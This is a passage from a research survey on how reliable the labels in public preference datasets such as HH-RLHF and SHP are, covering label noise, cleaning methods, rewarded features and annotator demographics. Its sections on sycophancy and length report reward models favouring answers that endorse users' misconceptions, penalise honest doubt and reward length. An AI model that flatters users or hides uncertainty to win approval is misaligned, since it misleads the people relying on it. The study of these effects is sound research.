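Agreement also depends on the question. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. People who combine two criteria can weigh them differently even if they agree on each. Anthropic's helpfulness task asked for the more "helpful *and honest*" reply, so some of the disagreement in its labels may come from that wording.

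### Using models to find wrong labels

Paying people to recheck labels is expensive, so most estimates of label error rely on models. Wang and colleagues, mainly at Fudan University, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, giving each the same data in a different order. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, which means the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on labels that favoured the chosen one.

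To check whether these labels were wrong, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set, which they sorted by the same average and divided into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest averages, 54.4% where the average was near zero, and 16.4% in the lowest group. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing.

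This is good evidence that the lowest-scoring labels contradict the rest of the dataset. If workers had guessed on those pairs, GPT-4's choices would have matched about half of their labels, not a sixth. It is weaker evidence that a quarter of the labels are mistakes. Suppose three people in four would choose answer A in every pair. One label in four would then favour B without being a mistake, and a perfect reward model would still score A higher every time. The ten reward models and GPT-4 may also share a bias, perhaps towards longer answers, that some workers didn't have.

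In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a different method. Their algorithm represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers, finds the texts closest to it, and flags its label if most of them have a different one. Across 11 safety datasets, it flagged an average of 6.16% of labels. The highest figure was 15.11%, for Anthropic's harmlessness pairs.

Neither number measures how often preferences were reversed. Seven of the 11 datasets are different labels for one collection of online comments, and these lower the average. Zhu and colleagues split each Anthropic pair into two conversations and labelled one "harmless" and the other "harmful". The audit of HH-RLHF showed that both answers in a pair are often harmful, so this method creates false labels even where the worker chose correctly. Zhu and colleagues name this as the main cause of the noise.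 They estimated that a truly harmless conversation and a truly harmful one had the same chance, 50.2%, of getting the "harmless" label, so the preferred answer's label contains almost no information about whether that answer is safe.

The one check against human annotators suggests caution about such algorithms in general. Annotators re-examined 1,000 online comments whose toxicity labels the algorithm had flagged as wrong and 1,000 that it had not flagged. They confirmed 415 of the flags and found 189 more errors among the unflagged comments. Since the algorithm flagged under 5% of this dataset, those rates would put the true share of errors near 20%. The annotators may have judged toxicity more strictly or loosely than the original ones did, but in that case the algorithm's count is not a reliable error rate either.

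### Adding noise on purpose

Researchers can also study label noise by adding more of it. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, a study from Apple and Stanford, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed random labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models of various sizes on the results. One of the datasets, LMSYS, contains votes from the public chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena. The table shows the share of its best accuracy that each reward model kept with 30% of the labels reversed.

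| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The researchers conclude that all four datasets tolerate noise well. This makes sense, since accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. But the percentages overstate that tolerance, because a model that guesses still gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave the model at about 55%, with roughly a quarter of its original lead over guessing.

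HH-RLHF has the largest loss for three of the four starting models. The exception is Llama 2 Chat, whose training, according to Shen and colleagues, had already included part of HH-RLHF. As the researchers added noise, the reward models' predictions also moved faster towards 50% for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other two datasets. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF may already have had more noise. If a quarter of its labels were already wrong, reversing a random 30% of all its labels would correct some errors but leave 40% wrong, close to the 50% at which labels are useless.

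Another possible explanation is that many HH-RLHF comparisons are near ties, since the two answers in a pair tend to be much more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair. A near tie and a noisy label both give a reward model little to learn from, and this experiment can't separate them. It also doesn't cover SHP, because the researchers excluded Reddit data over the site's terms of service.

They also found that a smaller, more suitable dataset could outperform a larger one. On RewardBench, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, apparently in the safety category, where PKU-SafeRLHF was the strongest of the four datasets at every size.

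### Do newer datasets have better labels?

Newer datasets have label problems too. Djuhera and colleagues found that the labels in four of them, TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, agreed with the reward model FsfairX only 70–80% of the time. Agreement was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot. In HelpSteer the chosen and rejected answers usually had similar scores, so many of the disputed labels there may come from near ties.

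The estimated share of wrong labels depends on the judge's accuracy. FsfairX averaged about 85% on RewardBench's main categories. If it was also wrong on 15% of these pairs, and its errors were independent of the labels' errors, 75% agreement would mean that about 14% of the labels are wrong. If it was wrong on 25% of the pairs, all the labels could be right.

FsfairX isn't independent of the labels either. It probably trained on two of these datasets, and a third, TuluDPO, overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. FsfairX should therefore agree with the labels more often than a model trained on other data would, so the true disagreement could be larger. But a conflict between FsfairX and an UltraFeedback label doesn't show that GPT-4 mislabelled the example if FsfairX learned a different standard from Reddit voters and crowdworkers. The 70–80% agreement is best read as how often two imperfect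 sets of preferences match.

### When people contradict themselves

None of these studies can show whether a person had a preference at all. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should establish this before they decide how to combine people's labels. They draw on decades of survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

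In HH-RLHF and similar datasets, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which a person's repeated judgments can be compared. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference, because the content gave people nothing to have a view about. In another 14, people seemed to form a preference on the spot. For example, one person's score for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model fell from 87 to 54, perhaps because the reply first seemed balanced and later evasive.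 The researchers selected all 44 cases for their inconsistency, so these shares don't show that most preference labels reflect no real preference.

PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. About 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, one person gave a rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

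People who were more inconsistent than average rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If the lower ratings come from careless or unstable judgement, averaging over more people will not remove the error, because it pushes the ratings in one direction.

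But part of this pattern may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, so strict raters will tend to look consistent whether or not they think harder. Removing inconsistent raters would then also remove lenient ones, so the changed verdicts would partly reflect real disagreement about harm.

The 18.6% also can't be applied directly to HH-RLHF, because its workers chose between two concrete replies instead of rating prompts on a scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such choices can be more direct, and that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Preferences are likely to be less stable for the red-team pairs, where workers often had to decide which of two bad replies was more harmful.

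### What cleaning has gained

Defenders of public preference data can reply that label noise is a known problem with known fixes. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) is the broadest test of those fixes. Yeh and Li applied 13 cleaning methods to HH-RLHF and three other datasets. Some methods remove suspect pairs, while others keep them and flip their labels. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each version of the data, ran DPO, and scored the resulting answers with a separate reward model.

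| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward models trained on the same data, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
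| Reward models trained on the same data, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with a majority of six public reward models gave the best average score on every dataset. The gains were substantial for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF and small for the other two datasets. Flipping those labels instead worked nearly as well on HH-RLHF but very badly on PKU-SafeRLHF. If both answers are harmful, or the prompt is too vague to answer well, flipping the label gives the model a different bad example to imitate.

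The method in the last row uses neither the labels nor the answers, yet it improved the HH-RLHF score by more than half as much as the best method did. Some of the benefit of "cleaning" therefore probably comes from dropping poor prompts rather than from dealing with label errors.

The results for flipping also conflict with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues had found that flipping the lowest-scoring labels in HH-RLHF helped their reward models. But when Yeh and Li flipped labels using a similar method and trained a language model on them with DPO, the score for its answers fell from 6.00 to 5.25. Flipping may help a reward model rank answers while giving a language model worse answers to learn from.

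Other fixes change the loss function instead of the data. Label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues tried, treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. With a target of 90%, for example, widening the gap between the two responses' scores beyond 2.20 no longer lowers the loss. They combined it with a margin that requires a larger gap where the ten reward models agreed strongly. Reinforcement learning became more stable, and GPT-4 judged the resulting models clearly better on harmful prompts and less clearly better on ordinary requests. However, the standard reward model was better at predicting the original validation labels. The researchers attributed this to overfitting to noise, but it could also mean that the modified models had moved away from the workers' preferences and towards GPT-4's.

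Noise-tolerant versions of DPO don't seem to be a substitute for cleaning. Without cleaning, rDPO, which allows for some flipped labels, scored below ordinary DPO on all four of Yeh and Li's datasets. On HH-RLHF, removing the disputed pairs raised rDPO's score from 4.24 to 5.39.

Another option is to select easy pairs, meaning those with low training loss. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that reward models generalized better when trained on the half of HH-RLHF with the lowest loss than on the half with the highest loss or the half where the loss varied most. But a pair can be easy because one answer is obviously better or because one has a superficial feature common among preferred answers, so this method could reinforce a systematic error.

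The gains from UltraMix, the mixture that Djuhera and colleagues built from their five datasets, are also hard to attribute to better labels. Their first version kept only pairs with good prompts, high scores and labels that FsfairX agreed with. A Llama model trained on it averaged only 54.16 across benchmarks, compared with 53.96 when trained on TuluDPO. Adding back about 20,000 pairs, mostly on mathematics and code, raised the average to 56.04. Removing pairs whose labels FsfairX disagreed with did no harm, but the choice of tasks seems to have mattered more.

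All of these repairs replace human judgement with a model's at some point. Yeh and Li used reward models to choose the pairs and another reward model to score the results, so a bias that these models share would count as an improvement. They acknowledge that without verified labels, they can't say how many of the pairs they removed were mislabelled or how many mislabelled pairs remain. A filter that follows the majority also can't tell a careless worker from a careful one with an unusual view, so it removes both.

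## What kinds of answer do the labels reward?

Cleaning a dataset removes labels that conflict with the majority, but it doesn't remove habits that most labellers share, including ones nobody meant to teach a model, such as a dislike of answers that admit doubt. Most studies of these habits test whether one feature, chosen in advance, predicts the labels, so they can't reveal features that nobody thought to test. Movva and colleagues instead used an algorithm to search for features in seven datasets, including HH-RLHF and SHP-2.

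### Finding preferences that nobody has named

The method starts by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a list that represents how the two differ, but people can't interpret it. Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild this list from the values of only a few features. It has 32 features for the whole dataset and uses about four for each pair, so each feature has to capture a common difference. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value that answer B does. For the two answers about cooked rice, the network might use one feature for friendliness and another for web links.

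To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes the difference between the answers in a short phrase. A smaller model, given only the phrase, then judges which answer fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. If these judgements don't correlate with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature. They kept 24 of the 32 features for HH-RLHF and 25 for the Reddit data.

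Only then do the labels come in. For each feature, a logistic regression predicts the choice from the feature's value $z$ and the difference in word count $\ell$:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how well the feature predicts the choice when length is held constant. Without the length term, many features would just be proxies for length, since detailed answers are usually long.

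Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate, which is how often an answer wins when it has the feature minus how often it wins when its rival has it. They put the two answers in random order, so a change of −14 points means an answer wins about 43% of the time when it has the feature and 57% of the time when its rival does.

The method can't show that a feature caused anyone's choice. For example, answers that mention children win more often in HH-RLHF, but workers may have been responding to something else those answers share. A model can still learn to favour such answers.

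The features also leave much of HH-RLHF unexplained. On a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features score 0.717 for Reddit votes and an ordinary reward model scores 0.833, so the features achieve 65% of the reward model's lead over guessing. For HH-RLHF, the scores are 0.587 and 0.789, and the share is only 30%. One reason may be that the features describe the answers but not the prompt, and a model needs the prompt to predict whether a refusal wins. When the researchers let a simpler predictor combine information from the prompt and the answers, its score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

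### What wins in HH-RLHF and on Reddit

Movva and colleagues left out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems. They also filtered SHP-2 more strictly than its makers had. The winning comment needed at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser, and no subreddit could supply more than 1,000 pairs. Engineering and cooking therefore make up a much smaller share of their data than of SHP.

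| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone, no swearing | +14 | 11% |
| | Ends with a general question such as "Anything else?" | +8 | 9% |
| | Mentions children | +8 | 6% |
| | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
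| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |
| | Definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| | Slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |
| | Joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 | 11% |
| | Brief reply without substance | −12 | 8% |

Anthropic wanted the labels to penalize help with violence, which is the purpose of the red-team data, but small models trained on that data also refused safe questions that named certain ethnic groups. The penalty for uncertainty is just as large and applies to more than twice as many pairs.

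It isn't clear how much of that penalty applies to honest doubt. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, a closely related feature covered answers that deflect by "expressing confusion or lack of knowledge". That description fits both an assistant that says it can't look up today's air fares and one that didn't understand the question. Many answers in HH-RLHF came from early models that often failed, so workers may mostly have been rejecting confusion, but a reward model could still learn to penalise honest doubt as well.

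The Reddit figures call for more caution. The effect of jokes is probably not statistically significant, since 15 of the 25 features have larger effects and only 12 predict the votes significantly. Some of the feature descriptions also conflict. Concise, direct advice gains 31 points, a long explanation or personal anecdote gains 29, and detailed replies of several sentences lose 10. Reddit users can't want all of this at once, so the short descriptions must leave out part of what the features detect. Movva and colleagues recommend reading the underlying examples before acting on a description.

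Revel and colleagues compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open project, which gives a better idea of what HH-RLHF changes in a reward model. One had trained on three datasets, and the other on the same three plus HH-RLHF. They estimated how many points each feature labelled by GPT-4 Turbo added to an answer's score. In the model trained without HH-RLHF, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features. In the model trained with it, the harmless text scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

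In this case HH-RLHF moved a reward model towards Anthropic's stated aims and away from polish, but the change was far from complete. The second model agreed with 74% of the human labels, up from 57%, but it got 8% of the pairs wrong that the first had got right. It also disagreed with the labels more often when the researchers rewrote the texts in a more positive tone.

### The same feature, liked and disliked

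The autoencoder learns separate features for each dataset, so its results aren't directly comparable between datasets. Movva and colleagues therefore chose twelve general features and used a language model to judge which answer showed more of each one in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They then estimated each feature's effect on win rate as before, with length held constant.

Direct, specific answers did well across the datasets, but many other features helped in some datasets and hurt in others. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chances on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but lowered them in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped in Chatbot Arena, while in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature in the test. Reddit users liked answers that criticized something and stressed its drawbacks, but Community Alignment's annotators disliked them. The datasets generally split into two groups,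 with Reddit and Chatbot Arena in one and the three datasets with recruited annotators in the other. This second test also makes the Reddit preference for jokes more believable than the 3-point estimate alone does.

Developers who combine these datasets also combine their conflicting preferences. Suppose that jokes win 55% of the time in Reddit pairs and 45% in HH-RLHF pairs, and that a mixture contains equal numbers of both. Jokes then win half the time overall, and a reward model given only the answers would learn no overall preference for or against them. A larger share of Reddit pairs would favor jokes, and a larger share of HH-RLHF pairs would disfavor them, so two developers could use the same datasets and train reward models with different standards.

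Real reward models also read the prompt, and a Reddit post doesn't look much like a message to a chatbot. A reward model could learn to favour jokes in reply to Reddit posts and penalise them in reply to chatbot messages, much as Anthropic's larger models handled the two halves of HH-RLHF. The wording of a request would then affect which preference applies. Someone who describes a kitchen problem at length, as people do on Reddit, might get a more flippant answer than someone who asks in one line. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways, but they did not test which happens.

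The researchers did show that a developer can correct a single preference without dropping a whole dataset. In Chatbot Arena, an answer that refuses a request loses 31 points, often because voters chose toxic or sexual content over a refusal. A reward model trained on these votes picked the right answer to only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward model test, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Yeh and Li had found that flipping labels often does harm, but they flipped labels that didn't match other models' choices, without knowing what the pairs had in common, as the researchers did here.

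### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origins in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant.

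Together, the features predicted 71.3% of the labels in pairs the regression had not seen. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model reached about 72%, so the features seem to cover most of what is predictable. The 71.3% is much better than what Movva and colleagues got on HH-RLHF, perhaps because Sharma and colleagues used only one half of the dataset.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features with the largest effects, though not always the largest. Truthfulness also helped. On these numbers, the crowdworkers rewarded both flattery and truth, and didn't in general choose flattery over truth. The numbers don't show which they preferred when an answer couldn't offer both.

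Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained partly on the same helpfulness data. The reward model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers made the test difficult by choosing each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. The reward model was also trained on other data, including AI feedback, so the results can't be attributed to HH-RLHF alone.

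Agreeing with someone is often correct, which weakens this evidence. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used a language model to identify users' claims, judge whether each was valid, and rate how far each answer agreed on a scale from 0 to 6. In 18,060 cases from HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other one 35.5% of the time, equally agreeable 39.6% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time.

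The margin depends on what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is strong where the user is right and weak where the user is wrong about a moral question. It also shrinks from 12.5 points when the stakes are low to 2.9 when they are high. Both patterns are reversed in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple story that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them. This seems right for HH-RLHF except on contested claims, where a balanced answer would usually be better but annotators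 still tend to prefer the more agreeable one.

Models could still become sycophantic. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, the labels reward agreement for a good reason, but a reward model may learn only that agreement is preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out this risk themselves. They also found a source of sycophancy unrelated to preference data. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

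### Plain answers beat hedged ones

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced language models' overconfidence to preference data. They pooled HH-RLHF with three other datasets and searched the texts for phrases that express doubt, such as "I'm not sure", or emphasise certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The labellers preferred plain statements to hedged ones and did not favour emphatic ones.

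Half a percentage point is a small difference, but a reward model trained on the same four datasets had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues had it score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers opened. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain opening is preferred. Such short answers are unlike most of the training data, so the exact scores may not mean much, but their order is consistent with the labels.

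A plain statement can mislead people as much as an emphatic one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the start of an AI's answer. Participants relied on the AI about 90% of the time, whether it stated the answer plainly or stressed its certainty. When it hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. So if a model learns to drop "I'm not sure", people lose the cue that would have made them check.

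The pooled figures don't show how much HH-RLHF contributed, but the 14-point penalty that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF alone is in the same direction. Anthropic had asked workers to favour honest admissions of ignorance, but across the whole dataset that instruction seems to have had less influence than the general dislike of non-answers.

### Length

The evidence on length is less direct. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran their main experiments on three datasets that resemble HH-RLHF and SHP. The first was OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which have human labels, and the second took its labels from Stack Exchange votes, like part of SHP-2. The third, RLCD, used prompts from HH-RLHF, but a language model wrote a deliberately good and a deliberately bad answer to each. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and then used PPO to train a language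 model against it.

| Dataset | How often the longer answer wins | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column compares answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, their scores were almost the same, so nearly all of the improvement came from longer answers.

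Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that only measured how close an answer came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting models to the starting ones 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained with the real reward models. These judges may favor long answers, but length alone doesn't explain their preferences. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text and did no better than chance. Training for length, with a penalty for straying from the starting model, seems to have made the answers more informative as well.

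The labels favour the longer answer only 56% of the time, yet the trained model more than doubles the length of its answers. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models gave the two answers in most pairs similar scores. Where the scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in many pairs where the label favoured the shorter one. Length is easy to learn, and a few easy pairs can dominate training. Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often stopped the reward model from favouring length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. On Stack Exchange, training on balanced data produced shorter answers that the judges liked better, so votes can teach a model something besides length.

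The closest evidence on HH-RLHF and SHP comes from Movva and colleagues, who found many preferences in these datasets that remain after controlling for length. The labels therefore reward more than length, but length could still be the first thing a reward model learns from them.

### A count of values

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) asked more broadly which human values HH-RLHF contains. They identified seven groups of values from articles in philosophy and related journals. Five researchers then assigned each of 6,501 texts from the dataset to one of the groups. They agreed well on a trial set of 200 texts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement.

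| Value | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The researchers included both the chosen and the rejected texts, so the table doesn't rank what the labels reward, and justice's place at the bottom doesn't mean they reward it least. "Information seeking" leads because most users wanted information, and it would lead by as much if someone reversed every label.

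Obi and colleagues also trained a classifier on these annotations and ran it on all 338,704 texts in HH-RLHF, two per pair. People who checked 500 of its results, from the three datasets it covered, agreed with 84% of them. But the classifier reads at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. If it starts at the beginning, as such classifiers normally do, it will often stop before the final reply, the only part where the two texts differ. It can roughly indicate what people talked about, but it can hardly distinguish a chosen answer from a rejected one.

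The table still measures coverage. Few of the texts are mainly about justice or rights, so a reward model has few examples of what makes a good answer to such questions. It will probably apply what it learned from requests for information, where the labels favor direct answers.

### Tastes that made sense where they came from

Many of these preferences are reasonable in their original setting. A joke does little harm in a Reddit thread, which may have dozens of answers, because somebody else will have explained how to fix the sauce. Anecdotes can be good evidence when they come from someone who has had the same problem with the same oven. Voters may like definitive answers because the people who write them often know the subject.

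The crowdworkers' preferences can be defended in a similar way. A clarifying question uses up a turn, and one from a weak model may just avoid the request, so it is sensible to prefer an answer that at least attempts it.

Preferences can be misleading without their context. In Community Alignment, answers that stress environmental sustainability lose 34 points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user asked what to wear to a formal event and got a recommendation to rent or buy second-hand. The annotators were rejecting a digression, so their choices are weak evidence of their views on the environment.

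This is a good defence of the voters and annotators, but it doesn't justify using their labels elsewhere. An assistant usually gives one answer, so a joke replaces the advice instead of appearing beside it. A language model has never owned an oven, so if training rewards anecdotes about ovens, it will have to invent them. A definitive tone isn't evidence of knowledge in a model trained to produce it. The reasonable dislike of digressions about sustainability could also lead a reward model to penalise the subject even when a user asks about it.

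Developers can keep some of the context by giving the reward model the subreddit's name, as *ComPO* does. The model could then learn that a joke suits one forum and not another.

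## Whose language and culture do the labels represent?

A reward model can use a forum's name to identify where a preference came from, but the name doesn't add votes from people who didn't vote. If hardly any Nigerians voted on a question about cooking, sorting the votes more carefully won't reveal what Nigerians would have preferred.

A skewed group of judges doesn't always produce skewed labels, though. Suppose that two thirds of a forum's voters are men, and that 60% of men and 40% of women prefer answer A to answer B. Then 53% of voters prefer A, and with enough votes it will usually win, although a forum with equal numbers of men and women would be evenly split. If men and women agree, as they presumably do about how to sharpen a knife, the mix of voters makes no difference. Knowing who supplied the labels is therefore not enough to tell whether models trained on them serve some people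 worse than others. That has to be measured, and there is little evidence specific to HH-RLHF and SHP.

### The voters and the crowdworkers

Stanford warns that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and that no demographic information exists for the individual subreddits in SHP.

Surveys give more detail for the United States. Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026 which social media they ever use. An older Pew chart, *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*, is undated, but its overall figure for Reddit matches the 18% that Pew's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) gives for 2021. The chart therefore probably shows 2021 data, which is closer to the time of SHP's votes than the 2026 survey, since the dataset contains no posts from after 2022.

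| US adults who ever use Reddit | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 25% |
| Men | 23% | 27% |
| Women | 12% | 23% |
| Aged 18–29 | 36% | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 3% | 6% |
| High school education or less | 9% | 12% |
| College graduates | 26% | 36% |

On these figures, men made up about two thirds of American Reddit users in 2021 but only slightly more than half in 2026. Pew changed its survey method in 2023, so part of the change may not be real. Still, anyone who judges SHP by Reddit's current users will probably underestimate how male its voters were. In 2026, Reddit was also more widely used by Democrats and people who lean Democratic (32%) than by Republicans and people who lean Republican (20%).

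Pew's survey doesn't describe the people who voted on SHP's comments. It covers anyone who ever uses Reddit, and only a tiny minority of visitors vote. The engineering and baking subreddits probably also attract different people, and women could well be a majority in some of the 18 subreddits.

HH-RLHF depends on a much smaller group, including Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. About 20 people produced most of its early data, each contributing about 4% of the early data on average, so one person's habits could affect the labels as much as any demographic imbalance. Anthropic chose "select" workers by their writing, which probably favoured fluent writers of standard English.

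The red-team labels came largely from different people, a looser group of Mechanical Turk workers. Culture probably matters more in their part of the dataset. Most people would agree that a working recipe is better than a broken one, but an American and an Indonesian may disagree about whether a joke about religion is offensive. Anthropic didn't define harm, so the workers had to rely on their own ideas of it.

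Both datasets are in English, so they provide no direct evidence about what makes a good answer in any other language.

### Alignment, dialects and opinions about countries

To find the training stage at which a skew enters a model, researchers need versions of the model from before and after each stage. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares such versions for four chat models: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr. All four have about seven billion parameters and build on Meta's Llama 2 or on Mistral 7B.

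Ryan and colleagues list neither HH-RLHF nor SHP as preference data for any of these models. GPT-4 supplied the labels for Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling. Meta's data for Llama 2 Chat is proprietary, although it may have included public datasets. The study is therefore evidence about the general process of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. It can't show what Anthropic's crowdworkers or Reddit's voters contributed.

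The dialect test used transcripts of a word game that Americans, Indians and Nigerians had played in English. One player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other has to guess it. Ryan and colleagues cut each transcript just before the correct guess and had the models name the word. The base models were right about 5% of the time for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral, and their accuracy differed by only about one point across the three groups of speakers. After alignment, the gap between groups was as large as 17.1 points.

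Every group gained from alignment, but Americans gained the most. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from fine-tuning Mistral into the models that preceded Zephyr and Starling.

| Supervised fine-tuning step | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Mistral SFT (later Zephyr) | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| Mistral to OpenChat (later Starling) | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

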